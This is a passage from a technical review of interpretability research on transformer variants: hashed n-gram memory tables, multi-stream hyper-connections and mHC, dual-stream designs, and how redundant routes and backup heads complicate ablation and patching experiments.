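| No memory | 24 | 51.5% | 24.4% |
| Engram | 24 | 52.3% | 25.0% |
| Lngram | 24 | 52.9% | 26.2% |
| Lngram | 23 | 52.1% | 23.0% |

The 23-layer model with memory still beat the 24-layer model without it on average. It did worse on two of the five benchmarks, including MMLU, where all the scores are close to what guessing among four options would give. This is better evidence than similarity between layers, because it tests whether the model performs as well with fewer layers. But any change that improved performance more than one extra layer does would pass this test, whether or not it took over that layer's work.

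### How an injection spreads

In *Lngram v2*, Zheng, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured what happens to a memory's write after it enters the stream. They switched off one memory layer at a time in Keye2B, a model that takes images and text, and compared its states with those of the unaltered model on 48 inputs.

| Memory switched off | Positions | Change on entry, relative to stream | Change in final state, relative to stream | Final change divided by injection |
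|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second layer | image | 1.8% | 9.5% | 3.7 |
| Second layer | text | 4.3% | 11.6% | 4.9 |
| Fourteenth layer | image | 5.8% | 10.0% | 1.9 |
| Fourteenth layer | text | 0.6% | 11.2% | 2.4 |

By the end of the model, the difference is two to five times as long as the vector that caused it, so much of it must come from later components responding to that vector. Direct logit attribution would count only what the memory writes directly and could miss most of its influence. The growth alone doesn't show that later layers use the content well, since a random vector of the same length might grow as well. Switching off both memory layers changed the most probable next token for 6 of the 48 inputs.

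The later layers did not simply cancel what the memory wrote. The memory's output was also nearly at right angles to the attention and MLP outputs in the same layer, so it doesn't seem to duplicate them, at least within that layer.

The same memory had far less influence in a model newly assembled from separate image and language models. Its injections were much smaller, and removing them changed none of the 48 predictions. The lookup addresses had also been less stable during training. If the same content keeps moving to new rows, no row can store much about it. Between successive checkpoints, only 48% of the three-symbol addresses at image positions in the fourteenth layer stayed the same, compared with 79% in Keye2B.

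The addresses are also useful for interpretation. One symbol in the second layer raises the probability that the image contains a giraffe from 2.4% to 21.7%. A simple nearest-neighbour method, given all 128 symbols but not the stream vector, recovered 66–84% of the readable information about image content. Most of this information is spread over combinations of symbols, so a list of single-symbol meanings would miss much of it.

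### Engram in current models

Two current models use memories indexed by token sequences. In *Let the Gate Decide*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how to compress these memories and measured how much each model depends on them by setting every row to zero.

| | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next |
|---|---|---|
| Where the memory enters | blocks 2 and 15 | block 2 |
| Length of sequences | 2, 3 and 4 tokens | 2 and 3 tokens |
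| Rows fetched at each site | 24, of 256 entries | 16, of 160 entries |
| Short convolution | no | yes |
| Tables' share of the stored model | 39.7% | 27.6% |
| PopQA, with and without tables | 52.4%, 15.6% | 39.6%, 26.7% |
| TriviaQA, with and without tables | 82.8%, 68.4% | 75.4%, 65.7% |

Qwen's developers call their version "per-layer embedding", the name Google uses in Gemma 4, but it works differently. It enters the residual stream once, before the Gated DeltaNet (a recurrent alternative to attention) in block 2, and its content depends on two or three tokens. The model makes no later lookups of this kind, so the memory does not interfere with patching the stream after that block.

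Zeroing the tables lowers scores most on PopQA, which asks about little-known people and works. The DeepSeek model's answers remain well formed, but the facts are wrong. Cheng and colleagues had found a similar pattern when they switched off Engram at inference. Their model kept only 29% of its TriviaQA score but 81–93% of its scores on reading comprehension, where the text contains the answer.

They conclude that the memory is the main store of factual knowledge. That fairly describes the trained model, but doesn't show that a model needs such a memory to know these facts. If the 29% is a share of Engram-27B's score of 50.7%, the score without memory is about 15%, while the matched model that never had a memory reached 48.8%. On PopQA the two complete models were almost equal, at 19.4% and 19.2%. Training seems to have put facts in the table that it would otherwise have stored elsewhere.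 The reading results also bear on effective depth. If the later layers relied on the memory to recognise ordinary phrases, switching it off should have damaged reading more than it did.

The gate values partly indicate when the memory contributes. Cheng and colleagues show gates opening at the end of phrases such as "Alexander the Great" and "By the way", but from the eight gates per token, they selected those that best matched such patterns. Chen and colleagues measured gates more systematically in the deployed models and found that they tend to be small for common sequences. In the question "Who is the author of The Pianoplayers?", the gate in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is 0.035 at "The" and 0.20–0.26 at the three tokens of "Pianoplayers". When the memory tables are compressed to about one bit per number, the model names Ellen Gilchrist instead of Anthony Burgess.

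The gate can also vary greatly for the same row. In block 15, the sum of the squared gates for "a good" was 57 times higher in "key to a good holiday" than in "there is a good and clear reason". A researcher can therefore compute from the weights what a phrase would write, but has to run the model to find out how much of it enters the stream.

Each retrieved row helps set the gate and supplies content. Chen and colleagues tested these roles separately, as one can with an attention head's QK and OV circuits, by using compressed tables for one role at a time. Computing only the gates from the compressed table left PopQA accuracy unchanged, while taking only the values from it lowered accuracy by 4.0 points, about as much as using it for both. Small errors in a row therefore affect accuracy mainly through the content the row supplies.

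### A model that stopped using its memory

Not every model learns to use such a table. *Think Twice* (Vollmer, 2026) describes two models called Metis-1.6, which Vollmer built alone. The larger one, Logos, has about 10 billion parameters and runs its 20 layers twice for every token. During pretraining it also had a 1.77-billion-parameter hashed memory for two- and three-token sequences, injected at layers 2 and 5.

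Training nearly closed the gates. The average gate value at every injection site was between 0.0001 and 0.0031 after pretraining, and at most 0.0141 after further training. Deleting the memory from the pretrained Logos barely changed its performance on ordinary text, from 0.733898 to 0.733894 bits per byte. Deleting it from the released model lowered the loss on text from that model's later training by 0.0006 nats. Vollmer released both models without the tables.

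The memory adds slightly more to the residual stream than the gate values suggest, because the vectors being gated are long. At layer 5 of the pretrained Logos, an average gate of 0.0001 corresponded to an update 0.12% as long as the stream vector, so the memory vector before gating was roughly 12 times as long as the stream vector. But even the largest average update was below 0.85% of the stream vector's length.

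Vollmer offers two explanations but tested neither. Most layers in Metis-1.6 are Mamba-2 blocks, a recurrent alternative to attention that includes short convolutions over the last four tokens. Two of these blocks come before the first injection, so the model may already have detected local phrases by then. He also suspects that too many sequences shared each row, which made the lookups noisy.

Collisions alone seem unlikely to explain the result. Engram-27B's 5.7 billion memory parameters, divided over two layers and 1,280 entries per lookup, come to about 2.2 million rows per table. Logos had about 1.73 million, though it saw three times as much text. A difference in the gate may matter more. Engram compares the current state with the retrieved memory, while the gate in Metis-1.6 is

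$$g = \mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left( \frac{x^\top u}{\sqrt d} + b \right),$$

where $u$ and $b$ are learned but don't depend on what the lookup returned. It cannot reject a bad match and accept a good one in the same state, so if many lookups are noisy, closing the gate for all of them may be the best option. Cheng and colleagues found that removing their context-aware gate was among the most damaging changes to Engram.

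Two other details limit the comparison. A software error caused Vollmer's attention layers to train with a different optimiser from the one he intended, and he warns that all his conclusions about the architecture depend on this. Average loss is a weak test of knowledge about rare names, which the memory mainly supplies in the DeepSeek model. An average gate value near zero could hide a few tokens where the gate opens, so testing on PopQA with and without the table would be more informative.

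### A name, assembled or retrieved

Suppose a model has learned that Orla Venn, an invented musician, plays the violin, and must continue the text "Orla Venn plays the". In a standard model, an attention head in layer 1 might copy "Orla" to the position of "Venn". A neuron in the layer 2 MLP responds only when both names are present and writes one unit of a "violinist" direction to the stream. A later head moves this direction to the last position, where it raises the logit of "violin".

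In the Engram model, a lookup at the start of layer 2 fetches the vector for "Orla Venn", which contains 1.25 units of the same "violinist" direction. The gate is 0.8, so one unit enters the stream. Suppose also that the gate would fall to 0.5 if the layer 1 head had not copied "Orla". The table shows how much of the "violinist" direction ends up at "Venn" after each intervention.

| Intervention | Assembled name | Retrieved name |
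|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Change "Orla" to "Anna" in the prompt | 0 | 0 |
| Patch the stream of "Anna" over "Orla" before layer 1 | 0 | 0.625 |
| Ablate the layer 1 head | 0 | 0.625 |
| Ablate the layer 1 head with the gate held at 0.8 | no gate | 1 |
| Replace the looked-up vector with the one for "Anna Venn" | no lookup | 0 |

In the standard model, the ablation and the patch both point to the layer 1 head. In the Engram model, their effect is weaker and comes only from the head's influence on the gate, since the head carries none of the retrieved content. A researcher might misread this effect as evidence that the head carries three-eighths of the information about the name. Holding the gate at its original value makes the effect disappear, just as freezing attention patterns separates what a head moves from where it attends.

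Comparing a changed prompt with a patched stream also reveals the lookup. If replacing the word "Orla" removes the fact but replacing its stream vector doesn't, the information must have reached "Venn" by another route. Replacing the looked-up vector confirms this. The rest of the circuit, from "Venn" to the last position, is the same in both models, and ordinary patching works there as long as no later lookup occurs along the way.

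For a longer name, such as "Orla, Countess of Venn", a three-token lookup would retrieve only "Countess of Venn". An attention head would still have to bring "Orla" from further back, so the circuit would combine a title retrieved from memory with a name moved by attention.

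## Models with more than one residual stream

The per-layer embeddings in Gemma 4, the Bank of Values and Engram all add information to a model that still has one residual stream. Other models keep several streams at each position. Most of them build on hyper-connections, which Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024) of ByteDance introduced in *Hyper-Connections*. Each attention block and MLP still takes one vector of width $d$ and returns one. The only added step is selecting which streams supply that input and which receive the output, so extra streams add very little computation but do add memory traffic.

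### Three maps around each sublayer

Take one position in the text and call each attention block or MLP a sublayer. Let $Z_k$ be the matrix whose $n$ columns are the streams at that position before sublayer $k$. Each sublayer has three learned maps. The read map $r_k$, a list of $n$ weights, collapses the streams into one vector. The sublayer normalises this vector and computes its output $y_k$ as usual. The write map $s_k$, also $n$ weights, spreads the output over the streams, while the $n \times n$ mixing matrix $M_k$ recombines what they already held:

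$$y_k = f_k(Z_k r_k), \qquad Z_{k+1} = Z_k M_k + y_k s_k^\top .$$

In the original design, the streams start as $n$ copies of the token embedding, and the model sums them before the final normalisation and unembedding. With one stream and all three maps equal to 1, the design is equivalent to the standard residual stream.

The maps can be static (learned constants) or dynamic (adjusted according to the current streams). Zhu and colleagues trained models with about a billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. Using four streams lowered the validation loss from 2.811 to 2.791 with static maps and to 2.781 with dynamic ones. With a single stream, dynamic maps raised the loss to 2.819, so the gain depends on having more than one stream.

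### Why the mixing matrix needs a constraint

In a standard model, a write stays in the stream at its original size. With hyper-connections, it passes through one mixing matrix after another, so small gains compound. For example, a two-stream mixing matrix with 1 on the diagonal and 0.1 elsewhere multiplies what the streams have in common by 1.1. Over the 80 sublayers of a 40-layer model, that becomes a factor of about 2,000.

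Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *mHC*, found amplification of this size in practice. In a 27-billion-parameter model with hyper-connections, the product of the mixing matrices amplified signals by up to 3,000, and the loss jumped at around step 12,000 of training. Their solution, manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), forces every mixing matrix to be doubly stochastic. Its entries can't be negative, and each row and each column sums to 1:

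$$M_{ij} \ge 0, \qquad M\mathbf{1} = \mathbf{1}, \qquad \mathbf{1}^\top M = \mathbf{1}^\top .$$

Each new stream is then a weighted average of the old ones, so mixing can't increase the combined length of the streams. Mixing also preserves the sum of the streams, so it can't make the signal vanish. A product of doubly stochastic matrices is also doubly stochastic, so both guarantees hold at any depth. The same reasoning applies to gradients in the backward pass. The sublayers' outputs can still grow, as in any transformer.

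To obtain such a matrix, the model makes all entries positive and rescales the columns and rows in turn, 20 times. The result meets the constraint only approximately, and the largest gain in the 27-billion-parameter model was about 1.6. *mHC-lite* (2026) meets the constraint exactly by averaging permutation matrices, which only reorder the streams. With mHC, the final training loss was 0.021 lower than that of the single-stream model, and the score on the reasoning benchmark BBH rose from 43.8% to 51.0%. In large-scale training, using four streams increased training time by 6.7%.

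### The new virtual weight

Suppose a writer with output matrix $W$ is in sublayer $a$ and a reader with input matrix $R$ is in a later sublayer $b$. If the writer's activations are $u$, the write map spreads its output over the streams as $W u\, s_a^\top$. Each sublayer in between multiplies this by its mixing matrix, and the read map of sublayer $b$ collapses the result. With the normalisation scale held fixed, the reader receives

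$$R \,\big(W u\, s_a^\top\big)\, M_{a+1} \cdots M_{b-1}\, r_b \;=\; c_{ba}\, R W u, \qquad c_{ba} = s_a^\top M_{a+1} \cdots M_{b-1}\, r_b .$$

The virtual weights are therefore $c_{ba} RW$ instead of $RW$. The three maps combine whole streams without mixing the $d$ entries inside them, so together they multiply a message by the single number $c_{ba}$. This can make the message stronger or weaker but can't rotate it into another subspace.

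All heads in an attention block share the same maps and therefore the same coefficient. In the two-layer attention-only model with 169 paths, hyper-connections would keep all 169 paths and multiply each by a product of coefficients drawn from a set of six, one for each pair among the embedding, the two layers and the output.

The coefficient $c_{ba}$ can matter more than the weights. Suppose a model has two streams, and the writer uses only the first and the reader only the second. If each mixing matrix keeps 90% of a stream in place and moves 10% to the other, then $c_{ba}$ is 0 for adjacent sublayers, 0.1 with one mixing matrix between them, and 0.45 with ten. A composition score computed from $R$ and $W$ alone would be the same in all three cases.

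Zhu and colleagues calculated these coefficients for a trained model with dynamic maps and four streams. Sublayers depended mostly on the outputs of the sublayers just before them and of a few of the earliest sublayers. Some neighbouring sublayers had almost no connection to each other, so they effectively ran in parallel. The token embedding contributed to the input of most sublayers but was nearly absent from the final state.

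In mHC, the maps alone can't remove the embedding in this way. If the model adds its streams together at the end, the coefficient of any write in the final state is

$$s_a^\top M_{a+1} \cdots M_L\, \mathbf{1} = s_a^\top \mathbf{1},$$

the sum of its write weights, whatever the mixing matrices are. For the embedding, it is $n$. Direct logit attribution can then ignore mixing altogether, apart from the small error in the constraint. The read and write weights can't be negative in mHC either, so $c_{ba}$ never reverses the sign of a message. To delete earlier content, some component has to write its negative, as in a standard model.

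### What stays linear

With static maps, the streams are as linear as a single stream. The coefficients are constants that a researcher can compute from the weights, and the path expansion holds with the usual exceptions for attention patterns, neurons and normalisation.

With dynamic maps, an earlier component can affect a later one without writing anything in the subspace that the later one reads, because what it writes can change the read, write and mixing weights. In mHC, the model computes these weights by joining all the streams at a position into one vector of length $nd$, normalising it, and multiplying it by a learned matrix. This gives $n^2 + 2n$ numbers, or 24 for four streams, which the model turns into the weights after adding learned constants.

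Suppose a neuron reads a direction along which the first stream has the value 2 and the second has the value −1. If the read weights are (0.5, 0.5), the neuron's input is 0.5. Another component then writes a vector at right angles to this direction, so its virtual weights to the neuron are zero. If the new vector shifts the read weights to (0.9, 0.1), the neuron's input still rises to 1.7.

Researchers can record the maps for a given text and freeze them, as they do with attention patterns. Each coefficient then has a fixed value at each position, and the decomposition is exact for that run. But freezing the maps removes the effect in the last example, so researchers need a second run in which the maps can change to measure it. A weight-based survey of the model would also have to include the matrices that produce the maps among the components that read from the streams.

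All $n$ streams together remain the complete intermediate state, because the model computes the dynamic maps from them, except in models that also look up tokens, such as the four-branch models with Engram. If the next sublayer reads two streams with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, patching only the first replaces four-fifths of each entry's weighted input and leaves the rest from the original run. A weak effect from patching the second stream may only mean that this sublayer gives it little weight, and a later sublayer might still depend on it.

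### Ablate and Rescue

These equations allow streams to hold copies of the same information or to have entirely different roles. In *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) tried to find out which happens by intervening on a model they trained and released. The model follows GPT-2's design, with 36 layers, a width of 1,280 and 781 million parameters, but has four mHC streams. They trained it on about 3.2 billion tokens, only four per parameter, and it passed their test of factual recall on just 65 of 21,919 prompts from a standard set of factual statements.

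They first compared the streams within each layer using CKA, the similarity measure also used for Engram. By layer 12, the streams had separated into two groups of similar streams, apparently 0 with 2 and 1 with 3. The groups became less distinct in the later layers, and by the last layer all four streams were very similar.

Next they replaced a noun, verb or adjective in a prompt and patched one stream at one layer from one run into the other. Because the model rarely predicted the right answer, they measured the change in its whole output distribution using Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Patching stream 0 or 2 had more effect than patching 1 or 3. For most streams the effect was small or shrank with depth, but stream 2 still had a strong effect well into the middle layers.

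The main experiment removes two streams and restores one. Peng and colleagues ran the model normally, saved its streams and froze the mixing matrices. At one layer they set streams $i$ and $j$ to zero and measured the divergence $D_{ij}$ from the normal output. Then they restored stream $i$ from the saved run, which left only $j$ at zero, and calculated

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{D_j}{D_{ij}} .$$

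The table gives the recovery for every pair, averaged over layers, and the total of the two values.

| Streams removed | Recovery from restoring the first | Recovery from restoring the second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 84.4% | 58.7% | 143% |
| 0 and 2 | 80.6% | 74.8% | 155% |
| 0 and 3 | 71.1% | 66.5% | 138% |
| 1 and 2 | 58.5% | 81.1% | 140% |
| 1 and 3 | 66.6% | 82.4% | 149% |
| 2 and 3 | 72.8% | 71.5% | 144% |

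Peng and colleagues conclude that streams 0 and 2 are redundant, since either can make up for most of the damage. Streams 1 and 3 are similar, but restoring stream 3 recovers 15.9 percentage points more than restoring stream 1. The team found no pair in which both streams were necessary and neither helped much alone.

The inequality between the streams, which CKA does not reveal, is the more secure of these findings. Stream 1 recovers less than its partner in all three of its pairs, by 16 to 26 points, so the model depends on it least.

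The case for a special redundancy between streams 0 and 2 is weaker. If the damage from two ablations simply added up, the two recoveries for a pair would total 100%. All six totals are well above that, and 155% is only a little higher than the others. Totals this high can occur when two streams contribute to the same output, even if neither acts as a backup for the other, because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change. If removing each stream shifts the output equally in the same direction, removing both causes four times the divergence of removing one. Each recovery would then be 75%, for a total of 150%. This calculation is only approximate here because setting half of the streams to zero is not a small change.

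The experiment also provides little evidence about specialisation in the sense that matters for circuits, because it compares how much the model depends on each stream without identifying what a stream contains or which components use it. Zeroing streams may give later layers inputs unlike those they received in training, and freezing the mixing matrices excludes any effect that zeroing would have through them.

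### Other models divide the work differently

The streams in an mHC model begin as identical copies, and nothing in the design gives them different roles. Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov (2026), in *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections*, point out that relabeling the streams and their maps together doesn't change the computation. Stream 2 in one trained model therefore has no particular counterpart in another.

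In Alimaskina and colleagues' models of 120 and 360 million parameters, training mostly settled on one dominant stream, which supplied most of the sublayers' input and received most of their output. A crosscoder, a network trained to express all four streams through one shared set of sparse features, also assigned most features to that stream from layer 4 onwards. Past the first layers, the mixing matrices stayed close to the identity. Fixing all but every sixth matrix at the identity hardly changed the smaller model's perplexity on its validation text, from 26.22 to 25.93. When the researchers gave each initial copy slightly different learned scales, the dominance weakened and perplexity fell to 25.65. For models like these, tracing the dominant stream alone might recover much of a circuit, though they didn't test this.

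That shortcut would fail in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model with 284 billion parameters and four mHC streams. *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that a typical sublayer reads from and writes to about two streams, but not the same two throughout. Streams 0 and 1 supplied most of the input in the first half of the model, and streams 2 and 3 in the second. The streams also pointed in clearly different directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.40.

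Zhao and colleagues changed the maps of the finished model, without retraining, and measured perplexity on web text.

| Change | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|
| Keep the three largest read weights, or write weights, at each sublayer | 2.4%, 2.7% |
| Keep the two largest | 12.1%, 14.0% |
| Replace mixing in layers 22–42 by the identity | 1.9% |
| Replace mixing in layers 0–21 by the identity | 41.4% |
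| Fix mixing in layers 0–21 at its average over sample text | 0.2% |

The results in the last three rows make weight-based analysis easier. Between two components in the second half of the model, the coefficient $c_{ba}$ is close to $s_a^\top r_b$ because mixing hardly contributes. In the first half, the mixing matrices matter a great deal but barely need to vary with the text, so a researcher could replace them with fixed averages. The read and write weights still depend on the text. They usually favour the same stream for most tokens in a sequence, but Zhao and colleagues didn't test the effect of fixing them. A small change in average perplexity doesn't guarantee that a particular circuit still works after the replacement.

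Some newer models simplify the maps. According to Zhao and colleagues, Tencent's Hy4-preview has four streams with identity mixing, so the product of mixing matrices is exactly the identity and can be left out of the virtual weights. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next instead uses gates across four branches.

### Two streams with fixed roles

In all these models, each stream acquires its role during training. *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) influences those roles by giving the streams different training objectives. In *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, Kerce and Fox (2026) go further and fix the roles in the architecture, aiming to make circuits easier to find.

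Their model splits the residual stream into a token stream $x^t$ and a context stream $x^e$. The token stream starts as the token's embedding, and only attention adds to it. The context stream starts at zero, and only the MLPs add to it. Queries, keys and the inputs to the MLPs come from the sum of the two, but values come from the token stream alone:

$$q_i = W_Q\,\mathrm{norm}(x_i^t + x_i^e), \qquad k_j = W_K\,\mathrm{norm}(x_j^t + x_j^e), \qquad v_j = W_V\,\mathrm{norm}(x_j^t) .$$

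In the notation used for hyper-connections, every coefficient $c_{ba}$ is 1, except that it is 0 from an MLP to any later value matrix. Whatever an MLP computes at one position can therefore influence where later heads attend, but no head can copy it to another position. With the attention patterns and normalisation scales frozen, the token stream is a linear mixture of token embeddings. The path expansion that Elhage and colleagues derived for attention-only models would therefore apply to it in full, even though this model has MLPs. The token stream still depends on context, because it includes what heads have moved from other positions.

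A stricter version freezes the token stream at the original embedding and sends the attention output to the context stream. Values are then context-free in every layer, so the model has no V-composition.

Kerce and Fox also limit how the value and output matrices combine the parts of the stream that belong to different heads. They tested both ideas on small models, with about 23 to 29 million parameters, trained on grade-school teaching texts. The two sets of runs used different vocabularies and training lengths, so losses are comparable only within each set.

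| Set | Design | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting the stream | One stream | 2.58 |
| | Token and context streams | 2.67 |
| | Token stream frozen | 2.66 |
| Limiting exchange between heads | No limit | 2.42 |
| | One number per pair of heads, in attention | 2.48 |
| | No exchange in attention | 2.50 |
| | No exchange in attention or MLPs | 2.62 |

Splitting the stream raises the loss by about 3%. The 2.5% increase that Kerce and Fox highlight is for the mildest limit on exchange between heads, measured against a baseline that already has two streams. Their recommended design probably raises the loss by closer to 6% compared with an ordinary transformer. It is unclear how the increase would change in a large model trained on varied text.

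To check that the streams do different jobs, Kerce and Fox removed each one separately from a trained model whose loss was 2.85. Removing the token stream raised the loss to 3.89, and removing the context stream raised it to 3.12. The model therefore relies more on the token stream, which is almost inevitable because the wiring brings in all information about the text through that stream. If the token stream were missing from the first layer onward, the model would have no information about the text, so a loss as low as 3.89 suggests that it was removed later in the forward pass. Replacing the token stream with embeddings of random tokens raised the loss to 3.65, which is less damage than removing it caused, although Kerce and Fox describe it as more.

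None of this shows that splitting the residual stream makes circuits easier to find. The closest evidence concerns coreference, which means linking a word such as "she" to the person it refers to. In a model whose attention heads can't exchange information, one head attended most strongly to the right word in 48.3% of cases, whereas the heads in the unrestricted model reached 25–30%. A head with such a clear specialty is useful to a researcher, but the comparison is between models with different limits on exchange between heads, not different numbers of streams. Kerce and Fox leave detailed circuit analysis to future work. A direct test would trace a known mechanism, such as an induction head, in two models that differ only in whether the stream is split, and compare how many components and connections each explanation needs.

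## When two routes carry the same information: a planted bypass and backup components

In a model with a token table, a token's identity can reach a late layer through both the residual stream and the table. In Peng and colleagues' four-stream model, restoring either of two zeroed streams undid most of the damage. Removing one route from such a model may change little because the other still works. The same can happen with two attention heads in an ordinary transformer. Researchers usually have to remove two routes both separately and together to find out how they combine.

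Suppose two routes, A and B, both affect some output score, and call the fall in the score after a removal the damage.

| How the routes combine | Neither removed | A removed | B removed | Both removed | Joint damage minus sum of separate damages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition: each supplies half | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Redundancy: either is enough | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Joint necessity: the output needs both | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
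| Cancellation: A adds 1, B subtracts 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

When two routes are redundant, removing one at a time suggests that neither matters. When both are necessary, removing either one destroys the whole effect, so adding up the losses counts it twice. When two routes cancel each other, removing either one alone changes the output, but removing both changes nothing. Ablating a component from which both routes start removes both, so it also changes nothing.

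Activation patching has the same difficulty. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes circuits as combinations of OR gates (redundancy), AND gates (joint necessity) and ADDER gates. It proves that corrupting parts of a clean run can't recover complete OR gates, and that restoring parts of a corrupted run can't recover complete AND gates. In the table, restoring A alone after removing both routes raises the score from 0 to 1 under redundancy but leaves it at 0 under joint necessity.

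### A workspace with a planted bypass

Researchers rarely know in advance how many routes a trained model has. In *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, He and Wu (2026) built a small language model whose routes they could list, then deliberately added another.

Each input describes four objects, four people and four locations in short records, such as "The holder of football is Jeff" and "Jeff is in the room". To answer "Where is the football?", the model has to combine the record of who holds the football with the record of where that person is. The model has 6.9 million parameters and four modules. One module reads only the records of who holds what, another reads only the records of where people are, and the other two read no records. The modules run for four rounds per output token. In each round, all four write messages, and a learned weighting mixes these into one shared message that every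 module receives in the next round. This shared channel is called the workspace, after a theory of consciousness that the study set out to test. The model encodes each record separately, so without a bypass the two modules that read records can exchange information only through the workspace.

The off-switch test sets everything the modules receive from the workspace to zero. The transplant test leaves the workspace on but replaces a module's message with the one it produced for another input, the donor. He and Wu chose the inputs so that different uses of the message lead to different answers. The original records name Jeff as the football's holder and place him in the room and Bill in the hospital. The donor's records name Bill as the holder and place him in the kitchen. If the location reader ignores the new message, the model answers "room". If the message already contains the donor's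 answer and the reader only passes it on, the model answers "kitchen". If the message identifies Bill and the reader looks him up in its own records, the model gives the hybrid answer, "hospital".

Two further tests check whether the message acts by changing the reader's memory queries. If it does, restoring the original queries with the transplant still in place should bring back the original answer, and inserting the altered queries without the transplant should reproduce the hybrid answer.

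In four models without a bypass, the off-switch cut accuracy on such questions by 69–78 percentage points. The transplant produced the hybrid answer in 97.2% of cases, compared with 0.4% without it. Both query tests succeeded in 2,013 of the 2,015 cases that the transplant changed.

The bypass is a learned linear map that adds each reader's internal state to the other reader's input in the next round. It has 98,816 parameters, about 1.4% of the original model's total. He and Wu trained two models in each of two arms. In the zero-start arm, the bypass weights began at zero and could develop during training. In the forced arm, the bypass had ordinary starting weights, and the researchers zeroed the workspace on a random half of the training examples, so the model sometimes had no other route. They then analysed each model twice. The blind analysis treated the workspace as the only known route,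 while the informed analysis switched off and transplanted each route separately and also switched off both together.

In the zero-start arm, the models never came to use the bypass. No measure of its use exceeded 5 of 512 cases, and the blind analysis reached the right conclusions. An architecture can therefore contain a second route that doesn't matter in the trained model. The forced arm gave different results. The table counts cases out of 512 for each model, and "resampled" means the route carried messages from another input.

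| Forced arm | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with both routes on | 364 | 363 |
| Correct with workspace zeroed | 342 | 357 |
| Correct with bypass zeroed | 363 | 366 |
| Correct with both zeroed | 120 | 147 |
| Correct with workspace resampled | 268 | 279 |
| Correct with bypass resampled | 240 | 304 |
| Correct with both resampled | 109 | 124 |
| Hybrid answers after transplanting one workspace message | 76 | 134 |
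| Hybrid answers after transplanting three workspace messages | 158 | 211 |
| Hybrid answers after transplanting three bypass messages | 171 | 123 |

Zeroing the workspace reduced the number of correct answers by only 22 and 6. A blind analysis that relied on zeroing would correctly conclude that the models can do almost as well without their workspace, but it would miss that they use it when it is there. Transplanting one workspace message changed 76 and 134 outputs to the hybrid answer, whereas random noise of the same size changed 3 and 2. Both query tests succeeded in 305 of the 309 cases that the transplant changed. These tests require knowing where the workspace is and how its reader takes in content, but not whether another route exists, so the blind analysis could use them to correct its mistake.

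The first test failed because each route can largely make up for the loss of the other. Zeroing either route alone reduced the number of correct answers by at most 22, while zeroing both reduced it by 244 in one model and 216 in the other, close to the redundancy row of the first table. Researchers can run this joint test only if they know about the bypass.

The losses depend considerably on the type of ablation. Resampling the workspace made the models lose 96 and 84 answers. In Model 1, the separate losses from resampling the two routes add up to 220, not far below the joint loss of 255, so the effects look almost additive. The difference between ablations probably arises because zeroing only removes a message, while resampling replaces it with wrong content that competes with the right content from the other route. He and Wu also point out that training had prepared these models for a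 zeroed workspace, so the small loss from zeroing is partly a product of the experiment's design.

The query tests can't identify the route that carried the content. Restoring the reader's queries also undid the bypass transplant in 419 of 420 changed cases, because both routes act through the same memory lookup. Transplanting each route separately shows their contributions more clearly. The workspace accounted for 48% of the combined effect in one model and 64% in the other.

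A small loss after ablation can also mean that a route is unused. In another design from the same study, one module reads all the records and can answer alone. Zeroing everything the modules received from the workspace left 2,017 of 2,048 answers correct, much as in the forced arm. But transplanting the donor's shared message in all four rounds changed none of the 2,048 outputs. Zeroing gives similar results for an unused route and a replaceable one, while transplanting distinguishes them.

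### How far this carries over to transformers

The experiment is unusually clean because the researchers fixed which records each module reads and knew the right answer for every combination of facts. In a pretrained transformer, hundreds of heads and MLPs exchange information through one stream, and researchers may not have found all the routes for a given fact. Its training also doesn't switch off one known route half the time, so any redundancy has a different origin. The forced models answered only about 71% of questions correctly, compared with 98% for the main models, so their results are also a less precise guide to how a well-trained model would divide the work.

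He and Wu tried the transplant and query tests on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary pretrained transformer. The model first named the owner of an object, and in a later turn had to look up that person's locker code in a table. Replacing the stream at the name after an early layer raised the number of hybrid answers from 12 to 71 of 128. Because the model has no separate memory queries, they restored or inserted the attention weights at the answer position instead. Both tests succeeded in 70 of the 72 changed cases, compared with 2 for random attention weights that differed from the originals by the same amount.

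Here too, the name was only one of the routes. Ablating its keys and values in every layer lowered the number of correct answers from 100 to 69, so the model could presumably still work out the owner from the earlier text. The transplant works in a real transformer, but only for a carrier that the researchers had built into the task.

### Backup heads in GPT-2

Transformers can develop a second route without anyone planting it. The classic example is the GPT-2 Small circuit for the prompt about Mary and John, which Wang, Variengien and colleagues traced by hand in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). The circuit includes 26 attention heads, and three of them, the name movers, do most of the copying of "Mary" to the output. The researchers ablated these three by replacing their outputs with average outputs on sentences with three unrelated names, which preserve the grammar but remove the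 information about whom to name. Other heads, which the researchers called backup name mover heads, then started copying the name.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how well the backups compensate. When they removed the three name movers, the average logit difference between the right and wrong names fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight known backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing all eleven heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects. When they removed the name movers but froze the backups at their original outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57, so the backups' response compensates for part of the loss.

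They also prove that a perfectly dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in the intact model. Its activation, its gradient and the effect of ablating it alone can all be the same. A better test is to remove the known heads first and ask whether the candidate matters more than before. Let $z_M$ be the logits after removing a set of components $M$, let $S$ be the known set and $u$ the candidate. The change in the candidate's effect is

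$$\Delta_u = \big(z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}}\big) - \big(z_\emptyset - z_{\{u\}}\big).$$

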